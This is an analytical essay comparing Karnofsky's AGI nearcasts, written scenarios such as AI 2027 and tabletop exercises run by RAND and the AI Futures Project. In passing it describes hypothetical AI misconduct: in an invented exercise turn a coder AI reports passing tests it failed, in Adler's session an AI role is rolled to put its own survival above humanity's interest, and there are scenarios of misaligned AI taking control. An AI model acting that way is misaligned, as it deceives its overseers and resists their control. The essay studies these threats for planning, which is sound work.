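# Tabletop exercises and wargames about near-term AGI, and what they add to written nearcasts

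## Nearcasts, written scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames

In tabletop exercises and wargames about near-term AI, people play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and decide what to do as an imagined situation unfolds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the method to Prussia in the 1820s, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff introduced the rules to the army. Think tanks and forecasting groups have since applied the method to the arrival of AI much more capable than today's, which has no past battles to base rules on. Other people have written about the same subject, and one form of this writing, the nearcast, makes almost the same assumptions as the exercises.

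Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People dispute where AGI begins. In *Infinite Potential*, an account of exercises at the US research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others depend on how quickly a system could reach superhuman levels.

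### Karnofsky's nearcast

As a grant-maker, Holden Karnofsky wanted to fund work that would help the development of advanced AI go well, but, as he explains in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) has reason to slow everybody down, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong country or company will develop advanced AI first has reason to hurry. He had made little progress by arguing about this in the abstract, for a technology that might be decades away.

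He proposed answering the strategic questions under the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's. An analysis that makes this assumption is called a nearcast. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the eventual winner.

His example concerns an imaginary company, Magma, whose name he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra's earlier analysis of how AI systems might take over. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they have not already built it unknowingly. They train their systems with methods like those of 2022, in which people give a thumbs up or thumbs down to what a system does across a wide range of tasks, until it becomes very good at earning a thumbs up. Nobody can say much about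 what goes on inside the systems. AI products are on sale and may already matter to the economy, but AI does not yet do science by itself, and economic growth has not passed 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current world rate.

Karnofsky also supposes that Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety, without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one in the meantime, either because Magma is well ahead or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Much of the later advice is about what to do during this delay, so it would be of little use to a company that couldn't wait. Whether a company can wait depends partly on how its rivals behave, and Karnofsky stipulates that behavior.

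He recognized that these assumptions are in tension. If the world still looks like today's and transformative AI is a year away, change must come faster than he actually expected, and very rapidly. He kept the scenario because one large decision (whether to deploy this system) is easier to think about than the twentieth in a series of small ones, and because if the technology comes early, it is more likely to come fast.

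Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, which he called "speculative". First, it gives a starting point. Once it is clear what would be best if transformative AI came now, one can ask which expected changes in the world would alter the answer. Second, it directs attention to the cases with the highest stakes, because an early arrival leaves the least time to react and so makes thinking in advance more valuable. Third, people can repeat it, and if someone does a nearcast every few years and the recommended actions keep changing, that is a kind of feedback. Karnofsky would not call it good feedback, but he valued it because there is hardly any other for transformative AI strategy.

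His main reservation was that people are arguably "quite bad at reasoning about future hypothetical scenarios". He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and he ranked its conclusions far below those of good natural science. He went ahead partly because he found the evidence that people are bad at this weak (earlier futurists, for example, seldom put numerical probabilities on their predictions) and partly because he thought even a little clarity would be very valuable. He thought much depends on judging which features of a scenario are robust. For example, one can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

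Karnofsky says he is more comfortable predicting what technology will make possible than predicting which products people will use or how they will live. How a rival company or a foreign ministry would respond to Magma seems closer to the second kind of prediction. If so, exercises address the part of a nearcast that its author had least reason to be confident about.

### Other actors in the deployment problem

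The nearcasts do include other actors, who appear throughout *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, a follow-up he published later in 2022. The deployment problem is the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own. If Magma acts, its system may turn out to be misaligned and take control from people, but if it waits, somebody less careful may deploy first.

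To help with the second risk, Karnofsky imagines an International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the nuclear agency IAEA. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. IAIA tracks AI projects, presses companies to take safety measures, and can censure dangerous projects or have them shut down. Magma guards its models against theft, seeks deals or even mergers with competitors to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence about the dangers. Once it has a transformative and reliably safe system, it uses that system to find security holes, detect misaligned AI elsewhere and stay ahead of less cautious developers. If all this looks insufficient, IAIA can recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the credible threat of military force. Karnofsky also notes that a warning could backfire, since a government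 approached in the wrong way might conclude that it should deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do.

The rivals, the governments and the agency all appear in the nearcast and have motives, but one person decides what each of them does. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors" and see each other that way, because an optimistic setup lets him consider more of the possible strategies. He grants that they could trust each other less, and that IAIA might act as Magma's adversary. He focuses on these two because he thinks one can mostly infer from them what other actors should do. His approach is a fair way to work that out, but it provides much less evidence about what those actors would actually do.

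The deployment post treats the pressure to race as a fact, and suggests that deals between companies might ease it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong was not sure that companies have a strategic reason to race. The commenter found it unclear what OpenAI or DeepMind would do in the long run with a great deal of power, or whether either believed it would do something better than the other. On this view, much of the pressure is psychological, and quite small incentives might overcome it. The disagreement is about how particular people would act under particular conditions, which neither side can settle by rereading the scenario.

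*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan, reuses the name Magma from the posts for a responsible AI developer. It sets out a course for that developer and does not apply directly to governments, non-profits or outside researchers.

### Forecasts, scenario planning and written scenarios

A forecaster estimates how likely something is. The author of a nearcast supposes that it is happening and asks what follows. The two are easy to confuse once numbers appear, as they do in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, which extends the Magma case. One of its two authors, Eli, gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with a range of 10 to 50%. The other, Charlotte, gave it 56%, with a range of 42 to 78%. Neither figure is a forecast of how things will go for the world. Write N for the nearcast's assumptions; then

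P(no catastrophe) = P(no catastrophe | N) × P(N) + P(no catastrophe | not N) × P(not N)

and the 25% and the 56% are both values of P(no catastrophe | N). The probability of N itself the two authors left as a question for further research. The gap between them is instructive too. They had agreed on the company, its methods and its room for delay, and one of them still thought success more than twice as likely as the other did. They differed further on whether effort matters: Eli thought that doubling the work on reducing AI risk, or halving it, would shift the relative level of risk by about 3%, and Charlotte thought 0.4%.

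Scenario planning considers several futures at once, usually to find choices that hold up across them or to identify the futures that most need preparation. For example, *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets out a range of possible developments in AI and urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging. It is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025. A nearcast examines a single future in depth, and its author need not think that future the most likely. In practice, the two methods overlap. Eli and Charlotte described their work as "nearcasting-style scenario planning", and a planner could well include a nearcast among the futures considered.

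A written scenario is a dated narrative of one possible course of events, by one author or a small team. The Magma posts are barely narratives, since they have phases but no dates and consist mostly of advice. Dates force an author to be more specific about what happens and who does it, which makes a scenario easier to criticise. People also use scenarios to criticise policies. Scenario scrutiny, for example, tests a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. An author can also check whether the choices in the story form an equilibrium, meaning that no actor could gain by changing only its own choice. Either check can catch an implausible move, but the same author or team still makes every move.

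### How an exercise works

A tabletop exercise (an "exercise" for short) is a facilitated session in which people take roles and decide what to do in an unfolding situation. Play proceeds in turns, or rounds, each representing a fixed stretch of simulated time, which in military games can be anything from a few minutes to years. The facilitator runs the session and plays everything that no participant represents, from the stock market to the weather.

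After the players say what they do, somebody has to decide what happens as a result. This is called adjudication, and the facilitator often does it, according to OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background reading for a wargaming course given to the Australian forces. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four methods. Suppose one state's player orders its spies to steal a company's best model. Under free adjudication, the facilitator decides from experience whether they succeed. Under rigid adjudication, the outcome is set by a rule, perhaps a table of odds and a throw of the dice. Semi-rigid adjudication uses the rule but lets the facilitator overrule the result. Under minimal or consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators agree on what would happen.

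The choice matters because an adjudicator can end up as what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "dominant player", whose beliefs drive the story more than the players' decisions do. This danger is probably greater in AGI exercises than in conventional wargames, because a designer can check a rule about artillery against past wars, but there is no record of what happens when a government seizes a company that is about to automate research. The adjudicator has to decide what happens, and so takes back some of the control that a single author has over a written scenario and that the exercise was supposed to spread among the players.

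After an exercise, the organisers write an after-action report describing what happened and what they conclude from it. At RAND, a dedicated notetaker records the discussion and analysts then go through the notes. According to Smith and colleagues, the notetakers look for needs that participants state and needs that the discussion only implies. Identifying implied needs depends on the notetaker's interpretation, so readers of the report get an indirect account of the discussion.

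### Is a fixed crisis a wargame?

In this terminology, a wargame is an exercise in which opposing players make decisions that change each other's situation. Usage elsewhere is less consistent, and the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition. The exercises that Smith and colleagues describe are borderline cases.

Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparing beforehand. In the runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", they play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world whose technology and politics are similar to today's unless the scenario says otherwise. Nearcasts make almost the same assumption. On the first turn, the group discusses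 a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. On the second, set a week later, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading. The organisers prepare both turns in advance. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI agents.

RAND's exercises can arguably be called wargames. RAND itself has called them games, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also calls them "immersive simulations" on one of its pages, while RAND's Rich Girven prefers "tabletop". The UK Ministry of Defence allows for games with only one side and counts anything that resists a plan, including friction and bad luck, as opposition. NATO's handbook defines a wargame by players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback, and does not list an enemy player among these elements.

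Older definitions of a wargame are stricter. The US military's 2006 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School quotes in its teaching material, requires "two or more opposing forces". Peter Perla, a leading writer on the subject, requires players who represent the opposing sides. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* reproduces his definition next to a broader one by Graham Longley-Brown, which requires only an adversarial situation.

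The RAND sessions are tabletop exercises rather than wargames, mainly because the players' decisions have no effect on events. Smith and colleagues describe no step at which the recommendations of the first turn alter the second. The committee may advise shutting down networks or confronting China, but a week later it meets the crisis that the organisers wrote. The lack of an opponent matters less, since a facilitator could play the rogue AI agents and answer each of the committee's moves. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the political scientist Rex Brynen, who distinguishes seminar games, in which experts argue their way through decisions and then face the consequences, from structured discussions of a scenario without "causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences". Time does play some part in the RAND sessions, because participants look back at the end on their first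 responses.

The fixed second turn suits RAND's purpose, which was to learn what officials would try to find out in such a crisis and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had. Every group faces nearly the same problem, so their answers are easier to compare. But a fixed turn cannot show how an adversary would exploit the committee's mistakes.

A wargame can supply an adversary's view that a plan lacks. In the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed German submarine attacks on convoys. Players acting as escort commanders watched through a screen that restricted their view. In its first games, the unit explored how a submarine might best approach a convoy at night. The theory at the time was that submarines attacked from outside the convoy, but after these games the unit suspected that they were slipping in among the merchant ships, which proved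 correct. This account comes from a UK Ministry of Defence handbook meant to revive wargaming, and the ministry had little reason to dwell on games that misled people. The unit could also check its idea against the next convoy. Nobody can yet do that for a race to build transformative AI, where the rivals, the governments and the agency have so far done whatever an author thought they would. The question is what changes when other people play these roles.

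## How written AI scenarios and exercises came to be used together

Tabletop exercises about AI races predate Karnofsky's nearcasts, so they did not start as a way for players to act out the roles he had imagined, such as Magma, its rivals and IAIA. Intelligence Rising, in which companies and states race to develop radically transformative AI, began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise, and its developers gave it stricter rules the next year. Karnofsky proposed nearcasting in 2022.

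*AI 2027* is the acknowledged sequel to a written scenario that predates the nearcast. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the years 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but lost his nerve. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what he could say in public. He left in mid-2024 and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the sequel he had promised. The nonprofit published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

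People had also begun to connect stories with games before Karnofsky's posts. The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of debates between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people who disagreed with them, ended around the start of March 2022 with an open thread for questions. Nate Soares, one of the debaters, had asked for a very detailed story in which advanced AI goes well, typical of some range of outcomes that its teller finds plausible. A reader on LessWrong proposed using wargames to generate such stories. The games would involve little combat, since fighting the AGI was not the point, and a good deal of investment and diplomacy.

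The reader cited a war college course on Thucydides in which four of the five teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, although they knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. Persian activity threatened Athens' wheat supply from the Black Sea, and wheat was plentiful near Syracuse. The instructor said that decades of the college's graduates had missed this motive. Another LessWrong reader doubted that the method would work for AI, because military wargames have much more information to draw on. The proposer largely agreed, but still expected a game to help by showing how several factors interact, whereas almost all the written discussion considered them one at a time.

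### One documented link

The best evidence for a connection between nearcasts and later exercises is Eli Lifland, who helped extend a nearcast in 2022 and went on to co-write *AI 2027*. On 29 August 2022, Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* asked how Magma could make its systems safe. Three months later, "Eli" and "Charlotte" extended his answer in *Discussing how to align Transformative AI if it's developed very soon*. Eli is Lifland. LessWrong lists the post under the account name elifland, and the Effective Altruism Forum profile with that name links to Lifland's website.

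Lifland and Charlotte questioned Karnofsky's most convenient assumption, that Magma could safely delay for 6 to 24 months. They raised the possibility that companies will either cooperate, giving Magma more than two years, or compete and spy on one another, leaving it less than six months, with anything in between unlikely. In *AI 2027*, the companies compete. A Chinese rival is only two months behind the leading US company, the fictional OpenBrain, and has stolen the weights (the trained parameters) of one of OpenBrain's models. The story resembles Karnofsky's without the delay, but the resemblance doesn't establish where the idea came from.

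Lifland knew Kokotajlo's thinking by then. In *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, an interview with Ozzie Gooen after the release of ChatGPT, he named Kokotajlo's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI as one of the three reviews that had helped him most. He also wanted more people to write concrete stories of how AI might take over, so that the field could work out what might happen before assigning probabilities. Karnofsky had published a list of research questions to draw people into such big-picture work, but Lifland thought the list had mostly failed because the work offered no established career path.

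The acknowledgements in the AI Futures Project's *About Us* include Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma. This is only weak evidence that the project adopted nearcasting, since reviewers don't necessarily share a method or see theirs adopted. The two are among about eighty people named, out of hundreds who reviewed the text, and the list also includes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about claims that AGI is near. The project credits trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier successful forecasts, but does not list nearcasting. The precedent it cites is the US military's games about Taiwan.

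Someone who had worked on a nearcast joined a project whose founder already wrote scenarios, and the project ran exercises to improve its next scenario. On this evidence, exercises did not develop out of nearcasts.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They worked one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They were not aiming for any particular ending. In the one they reached, OpenBrain keeps racing and people lose control of AI.

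They then wrote another ending from the same branching point, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control, though they recommend neither the slowdown nor the race. The slowdown ending went through several versions. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain that it was harder to write because they had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The two endings therefore differ as forecasts, because the authors kept asking what was most plausible when writing the race ending, but asked what would most plausibly lead to a result they had already chosen when writing the slowdown.

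"AI 2027" relies heavily on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores for its account of 2025 and 2026. Once AI speeds up AI research in the story's 2027, trends become a poorer guide and much depends on what particular people decide. A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest system from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, may be misaligned. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. A committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to stop using the system while a Chinese rival is close behind.

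Such questions can't be answered by extrapolating trends, and this is probably where the exercises helped most. The AI Futures Project writes that the exercises and its other research forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussion, and gave it a better sense of the strategic landscape. This description is too general for readers to tell whether the employees' protest, for example, came from a player or an author.

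The number of exercises is also a little unclear. The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's page that about 25 exercises informed the text. The page dates from April 2025, and the project has amended it at least once, in November 2025. In its undated *About Us*, the project mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, and further down says it has run over 30.

These counts need not conflict, since 25 is more than a dozen and the figure of 30 covers every run, including any held too late to influence the scenario. The exercise works for 8 to 14 people, so 12 sessions would seat at most 168 people and 25 would seat 200 to 350. "Hundreds" of participants therefore fits the larger count better. The most likely explanation is that the project updated different passages at different times.

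Written scenarios and exercises now influence each other. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after a US company has built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Players therefore accept the stolen weights, the close race with China and the pace of progress as given. If their session ends much as the written story does, it only weakly confirms the story, because the AI Futures Project chose the starting point.

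### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes how to scrutinize a policy by writing a scenario in which it succeeds. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor is missing a chance to do better for itself. Real actors sometimes do miss such chances, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate, but the writer then has to give the reason.

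The writer then asks what would happen if misalignment were much harder to prevent than they expect, if the company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AGI took so long that China had time to build its own chip supply. After considering these questions, the writer revises the policy or the story and tries again.

The AI Futures Project considers it "a big red flag" if no plausible scenario emerges, but producing one proves much less. The project compares a plausible scenario to the blueprint and structural calculations that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on seeing them, but wouldn't award the contract merely because the firm had included them.

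The test works best on plans that claim to handle the whole problem. For a more modest measure, the writer can describe the future they expect, add the measure and see whether anything important changes. If it doesn't, the writer looks for a scenario in which it would, then asks how likely that scenario is and how contrived it had to be.

The project lists six weaknesses that this process can expose. Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to narrate it, that they have no idea who would do what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy, such as retraining workers displaced by AGI because retraining helped in earlier waves of automation. If AI takes over all knowledge work, office workers would have to move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human, and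 it is unclear whether there would be enough of these. Automated researchers would meanwhile be working on robots for the manual jobs too.

A plan may also leave out what happens once its goal is reached. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could hack China's AI programmes, threaten air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which. A plan may also depend, for no apparent reason, on somebody ignoring their own interests. It may rely on a treaty on AI safety, for example, but the countries that sign would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways out of it.

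Another weakness is that parts of a plan can be inconsistent with each other. The last on the list is that a plan can miss the important part of the problem, as with legal liability for AI developers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is using a possibly misaligned system to speed up its research fiftyfold, and must choose between continuing, when it may lose control of the system, and stopping, which would give China the lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to resolve this choice.

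The liability example is less convincing than the others. The AI Futures Project tests the law in its own scenario, where racing and misalignment are the hard problems, so a law aimed at some other danger was bound to look irrelevant. The project partly concedes this, saying that a defender of liability may be thinking of malicious use and that the two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible. That is a better argument to have, but it means a policy can fail the test because of the scenario someone picked.

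A careful writer can find most of these faults alone. Incentives the writer hasn't thought through are harder to catch, because a writer who has overlooked a country's way out of a treaty has no particular reason to notice the omission.

### A pause without a way to verify it

While drafting a scenario of how the US government should act as AI takes off, since published as *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project found an inconsistency in the draft. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification technology, much of which did not exist.

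If one of the two governments secretly keeps developing AI while the other stops, it will gain a lead. Each knows that the other is tempted to do this, so neither will trust a promise to stop unless a breach is likely to be discovered. The authors later added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the US effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

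For the verification technology to be ready when the first superhuman coder arrives, the programme to develop it must start early enough to finish by then. *AI 2027* has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If development took two years (a figure chosen only for illustration), the programme would have had to begin in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out. A gap in a scenario can therefore point to work that is needed now, and the AI Futures Project reports that writing out the plan changed its current policy priorities.

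The difficulty can't have been entirely new to the authors. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats already wonder how anyone could monitor and enforce an AI arms control treaty, and note that major datacentres are at least hard to miss. But China's overtures lead nowhere, so the story can continue without an answer. The authors had to provide one only when they needed a pause that would hold.

This is the strongest case for the written form, because the discovery came from drafting, without players. The authors had run many exercises by then, which may have helped them notice the problem, but they attribute the discovery to writing the plan out. Writing also let them fix the problem in a way that play doesn't allow. Players who agree on a pause and then find that they can't verify it have to manage with whatever exists on that turn, and an exercise that begins in April 2027 starts too late for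 a long research programme. The organisers could recommend one in their after-action report, or give the next group a different starting point. A writer can revise the scenario so that the programme starts earlier and see at once whether the pause has become more believable.

The draft could not establish that the two governments would sign, because signing was the intended outcome and the rest of the story was arranged to make it possible. Good verification removes one reason to refuse, but an American president who is ahead may have others, as may a Chinese leader who suspects that the pause will make America's lead permanent. Someone playing one of these leaders in an exercise is more likely to think of those reasons than an author who needs both governments to sign.

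### What a written scenario costs

The AI Futures Project admits several drawbacks of writing scenarios, and thinks the biggest may be anchoring, or giving one scenario too much weight. Even an author's best guess may be improbable. If a story passes through ten forks and the author has an 80% chance of being right at each, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of the whole path is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet working through the details makes the path seem more likely, because people tend to judge easily imagined events more probable, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. In 2022, Lifland and Charlotte wrote in *Discussing how to align Transformative AI if it’s developed very soon* that any individual story was unlikely to reflect reality, and that people would take such stories too seriously.

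A scenario has to be set in a particular year, and some readers seem to have taken the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firmer prediction than was intended. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that it did not know exactly when anyone would build AGI. At publication, 2027 had been its modal year, the single most likely one, while the authors' medians (the dates by which each thought AGI as likely as not) were somewhat later. The median can easily fall after the mode when a forecaster gives some weight to many later years.

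Writing a detailed scenario can also make someone surer of their views while they remain confused about the parts they hurried over. The project's answer is that abstract argument leaves even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can point out what remains. This seems right, but reviewers who share the author's assumptions will hurry over the same parts.

Written scenarios also invite disputes over details. An author can't easily write into a narrative that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", or mark which events the conclusion depends on, so critics may focus on details that hardly matter. *AI 2027* includes footnotes, expandable boxes and supplementary forecasts. These help a patient reader, but a scenario already takes longer to read than a list of principles, and the project recommends giving busy policymakers such a list as well.

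To counter anchoring, the project recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and it writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points to cover more of those worlds. Writing them is slow. The second ending of *AI 2027* took several attempts, even though it shares most of its story with the first. In a tabletop exercise, a new group of players can produce another course of events in four hours, but they begin from the same starting point and think far less about each step.

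## How the AI Futures Project's exercise is played

The AI Futures Project's exercise is a four-hour session for 8 to 14 players. The Project has published only short descriptions of it. When *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer to build an online version, a volunteer asked whether a write-up existed, because the *AI 2027* site had "precious little mechanical information". A reader can still piece together most of the rules from the Project's summary, the announcement of a later session in Montreal, and two accounts of a 2025 session.

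### The starting situation

The original version opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when China has stolen the superhuman coder's weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The AI Futures Project considers events up to this point fairly predictable for several reasons. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody has built an automated research engineer, doubts that any AGI company will soon have security good enough to keep China out, and sees the race to AGI getting closer. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, and their choices can't be predicted from trends.

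Unlike Magma, the leading company can't count on having time to delay safely, because a rival is already running a copy of the leader's best model. The organisers have also decided that Washington would not have stepped in earlier and that the company could not have protected its weights by trying harder, so players can't test either assumption.

The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a 2026 session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moves the start to January 2028, according to its announcement. By then a leading US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts on a growing range of other tasks. This AI has broader abilities than a superhuman coder but may not be faster. The announcement doesn't mention stolen weights.

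Nobody seems to have published a reason for the later date. The most likely reason is that the Project now expects everything to happen later. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted decisively to delay it. A game that starts in January 2028 leaves at least two years before that point. In *AI 2027*, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, about nine months after the original game begins. The later date may also be more practical, because April 2027 is so close for a group meeting in 2026 that players would keep comparing the fiction with the news.

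### The roles

The roles vary with the size of the group. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future* (Goldman, 2025) describes a five-hour session for twelve people, including Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January. Several roles were in the US government, including the president and the chief of staff. Others covered the leading Western AI company, the companies trailing it, the companies' safety teams, outside safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, the press and public, Taiwan, NATO, China and the AI systems. The Montreal version has only the US government, the leading company's management, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs.

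Both versions split the company in two. In the Magma posts, Karnofsky treats the company as a single careful actor, so Magma takes any precaution he decides is wise. In the exercise, one person may want to ship the next model while another, playing the safety team, wants to test it for longer, and the president can listen to either of them. Players can spend a whole turn arguing about a precaution that a writer could settle in one paragraph of a nearcast, and they may not end up taking it.

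Goldman lists the Chinese government and the Chinese AI companies as only one role. If one person holds it, that person has to imagine any quarrel between Beijing and a Chinese company, much as a scenario's author would. Who plays probably matters too. According to the AI Futures Project, past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Some of them know an American company or the US Congress from the inside. The Project doesn't mention anyone who knows the Chinese government that well, so China's moves may often be guesses by informed Americans.

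The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance asks players to do what their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want, so that the group builds the most plausible future it can. Adler describes the task as trying to achieve the character's goals, and adds that the group hoped to reach a peaceful ending. These aims can conflict. A player who pursues a president's goals very skillfully may behave unlike any real president, and a player who hopes for peace may make concessions that the character never would.

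The Montreal organisers also recommend *AI 2027* as background reading. This saves a lot of explaining, but players then arrive knowing two ways the story can end. The Project worries about anchoring its readers, and the same can happen to its players.

### What happens in a turn

A turn lasts about 30 minutes and stands for one to three months. In each turn, players talk, negotiate and plan, and then act. Four hours would fit at most eight turns, and the briefing and the discussion afterwards must take some of that time.

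Some actions are public by nature, such as a presidential order or an offer of talks. Others work only if they stay secret, such as espionage or a deal between two companies. The published descriptions don't explain how players keep an action secret. Presumably they take the facilitator aside or pass a note, as in many games of this kind.

The facilitator, called "Reality", adjudicates contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. In the session Goldman describes, the facilitator rolled a physical pair of dice, but only occasionally. In the UK Ministry of Defence's terms, this is mostly free adjudication. The Project has not published a table of odds, so the facilitator seems to decide both when to roll and what number counts as success.

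### An invented turn

The following turn is invented. It covers May and June 2027 and, for simplicity, leaves out the AI systems and most of the other players.

The leadership puts most of the company's computing power into using the superhuman coder to build a successor, and tells no outsiders. The safety team has noticed that the coder sometimes reports passing tests it failed, so the team asks for a six-week halt. When the leadership refuses, the team privately warns an official it trusts at the White House. The president, alarmed by the theft of the weights, publicly orders the company to admit government security officers, who will read messages leaving the building. China publicly proposes talks on AI safety and secretly orders its spies to steal the successor while it is still in training.

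Some of these actions conflict, so the facilitator has to decide whether the spies will attempt the theft before the security officers arrive. She estimates that the officers need a month to set up, so the spies face only the company's own defences. She gives them a little less than an even chance and asks for a roll of eight or more on two dice, which happens about 42% of the time. The roll is a six, so the theft fails, and the company catches one of the spies.

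The facilitator then decides how the president's order affects the safety team's warning. The ruling is that the team spent most of May arguing with the leadership, and that by the time it wrote to the White House, the officers were reading the company's messages. They intercept the warning and report it as a leak, so the president learns about the failed tests from a security report about a disloyal employee.

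The next turn opens in July, with a more capable AI. The president must decide whether to punish the warning's author, halt the project, or both. The leadership knows the president has read the warning. China is offering safety talks to the United States, which has just caught a Chinese spy.

Someone writing this episode alone would have had to decide all four actors' motives and plans, what each of them knew, the order of events, and whether the theft succeeded. An author who needed the president to halt the project would also have been tempted to let the warning arrive safely. In the exercise, the safety team's player wanted the warning to arrive but failed because an order the president's player had given for an unrelated reason got in the way. This accident came from two people pursuing different aims, and an author working out everyone's aims alone could easily miss it.

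The facilitator still invented the month that the officers needed, the odds of the theft and the interception. Another facilitator might have put the officers in place within a week. If she had required a roll of nine instead of eight, the spies' chance would have fallen from 42% to 28%, and hardly anyone could say which figure is closer to the truth.

### A person plays the AI

A person plays the AI systems and, unlike the scripted AI agents in RAND's sessions, can respond to what the others do.

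The player doesn't choose the AI's goals freely. Adler explains that the Project's team and many AI researchers, himself included, believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful systems might share human values or might be misaligned. In his session, a dice roll at the start determined the AI's goals. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler then had to work out what such a system would do as it became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful AI systems.

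Rolling dice for the AI's goals keeps its player from deciding in advance that the AI is a villain or a friend. If that player also keeps the result private, the person playing the chief executive is actually uncertain whether the AI is misaligned. This uncertainty is hard to reproduce in a written scenario, because an author who knows that the AI is misaligned can easily make the chief executive too suspicious or too foolish for the sake of the plot.

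The exercise is limited because the player is not a superintelligence. Adler acknowledges this, and expects that all his plans were probably worse than those a real superintelligence would devise. A person can't correct for this by trying harder, since they would need to be about as clever as a superintelligence to work out what it would do.

The limit matters more as the game goes on. A superhuman coder may be no better than a person at guessing how a president will react, so a person can play it fairly well in the first turns. The gap in ability between the player and the AI is widest in the last turns, when the AI has the most influence on the outcome. The time limit widens this gap, because an AI that thinks faster than people and runs as many copies could do an enormous amount of planning in two months, but its player gets the same half hour as the president's player.

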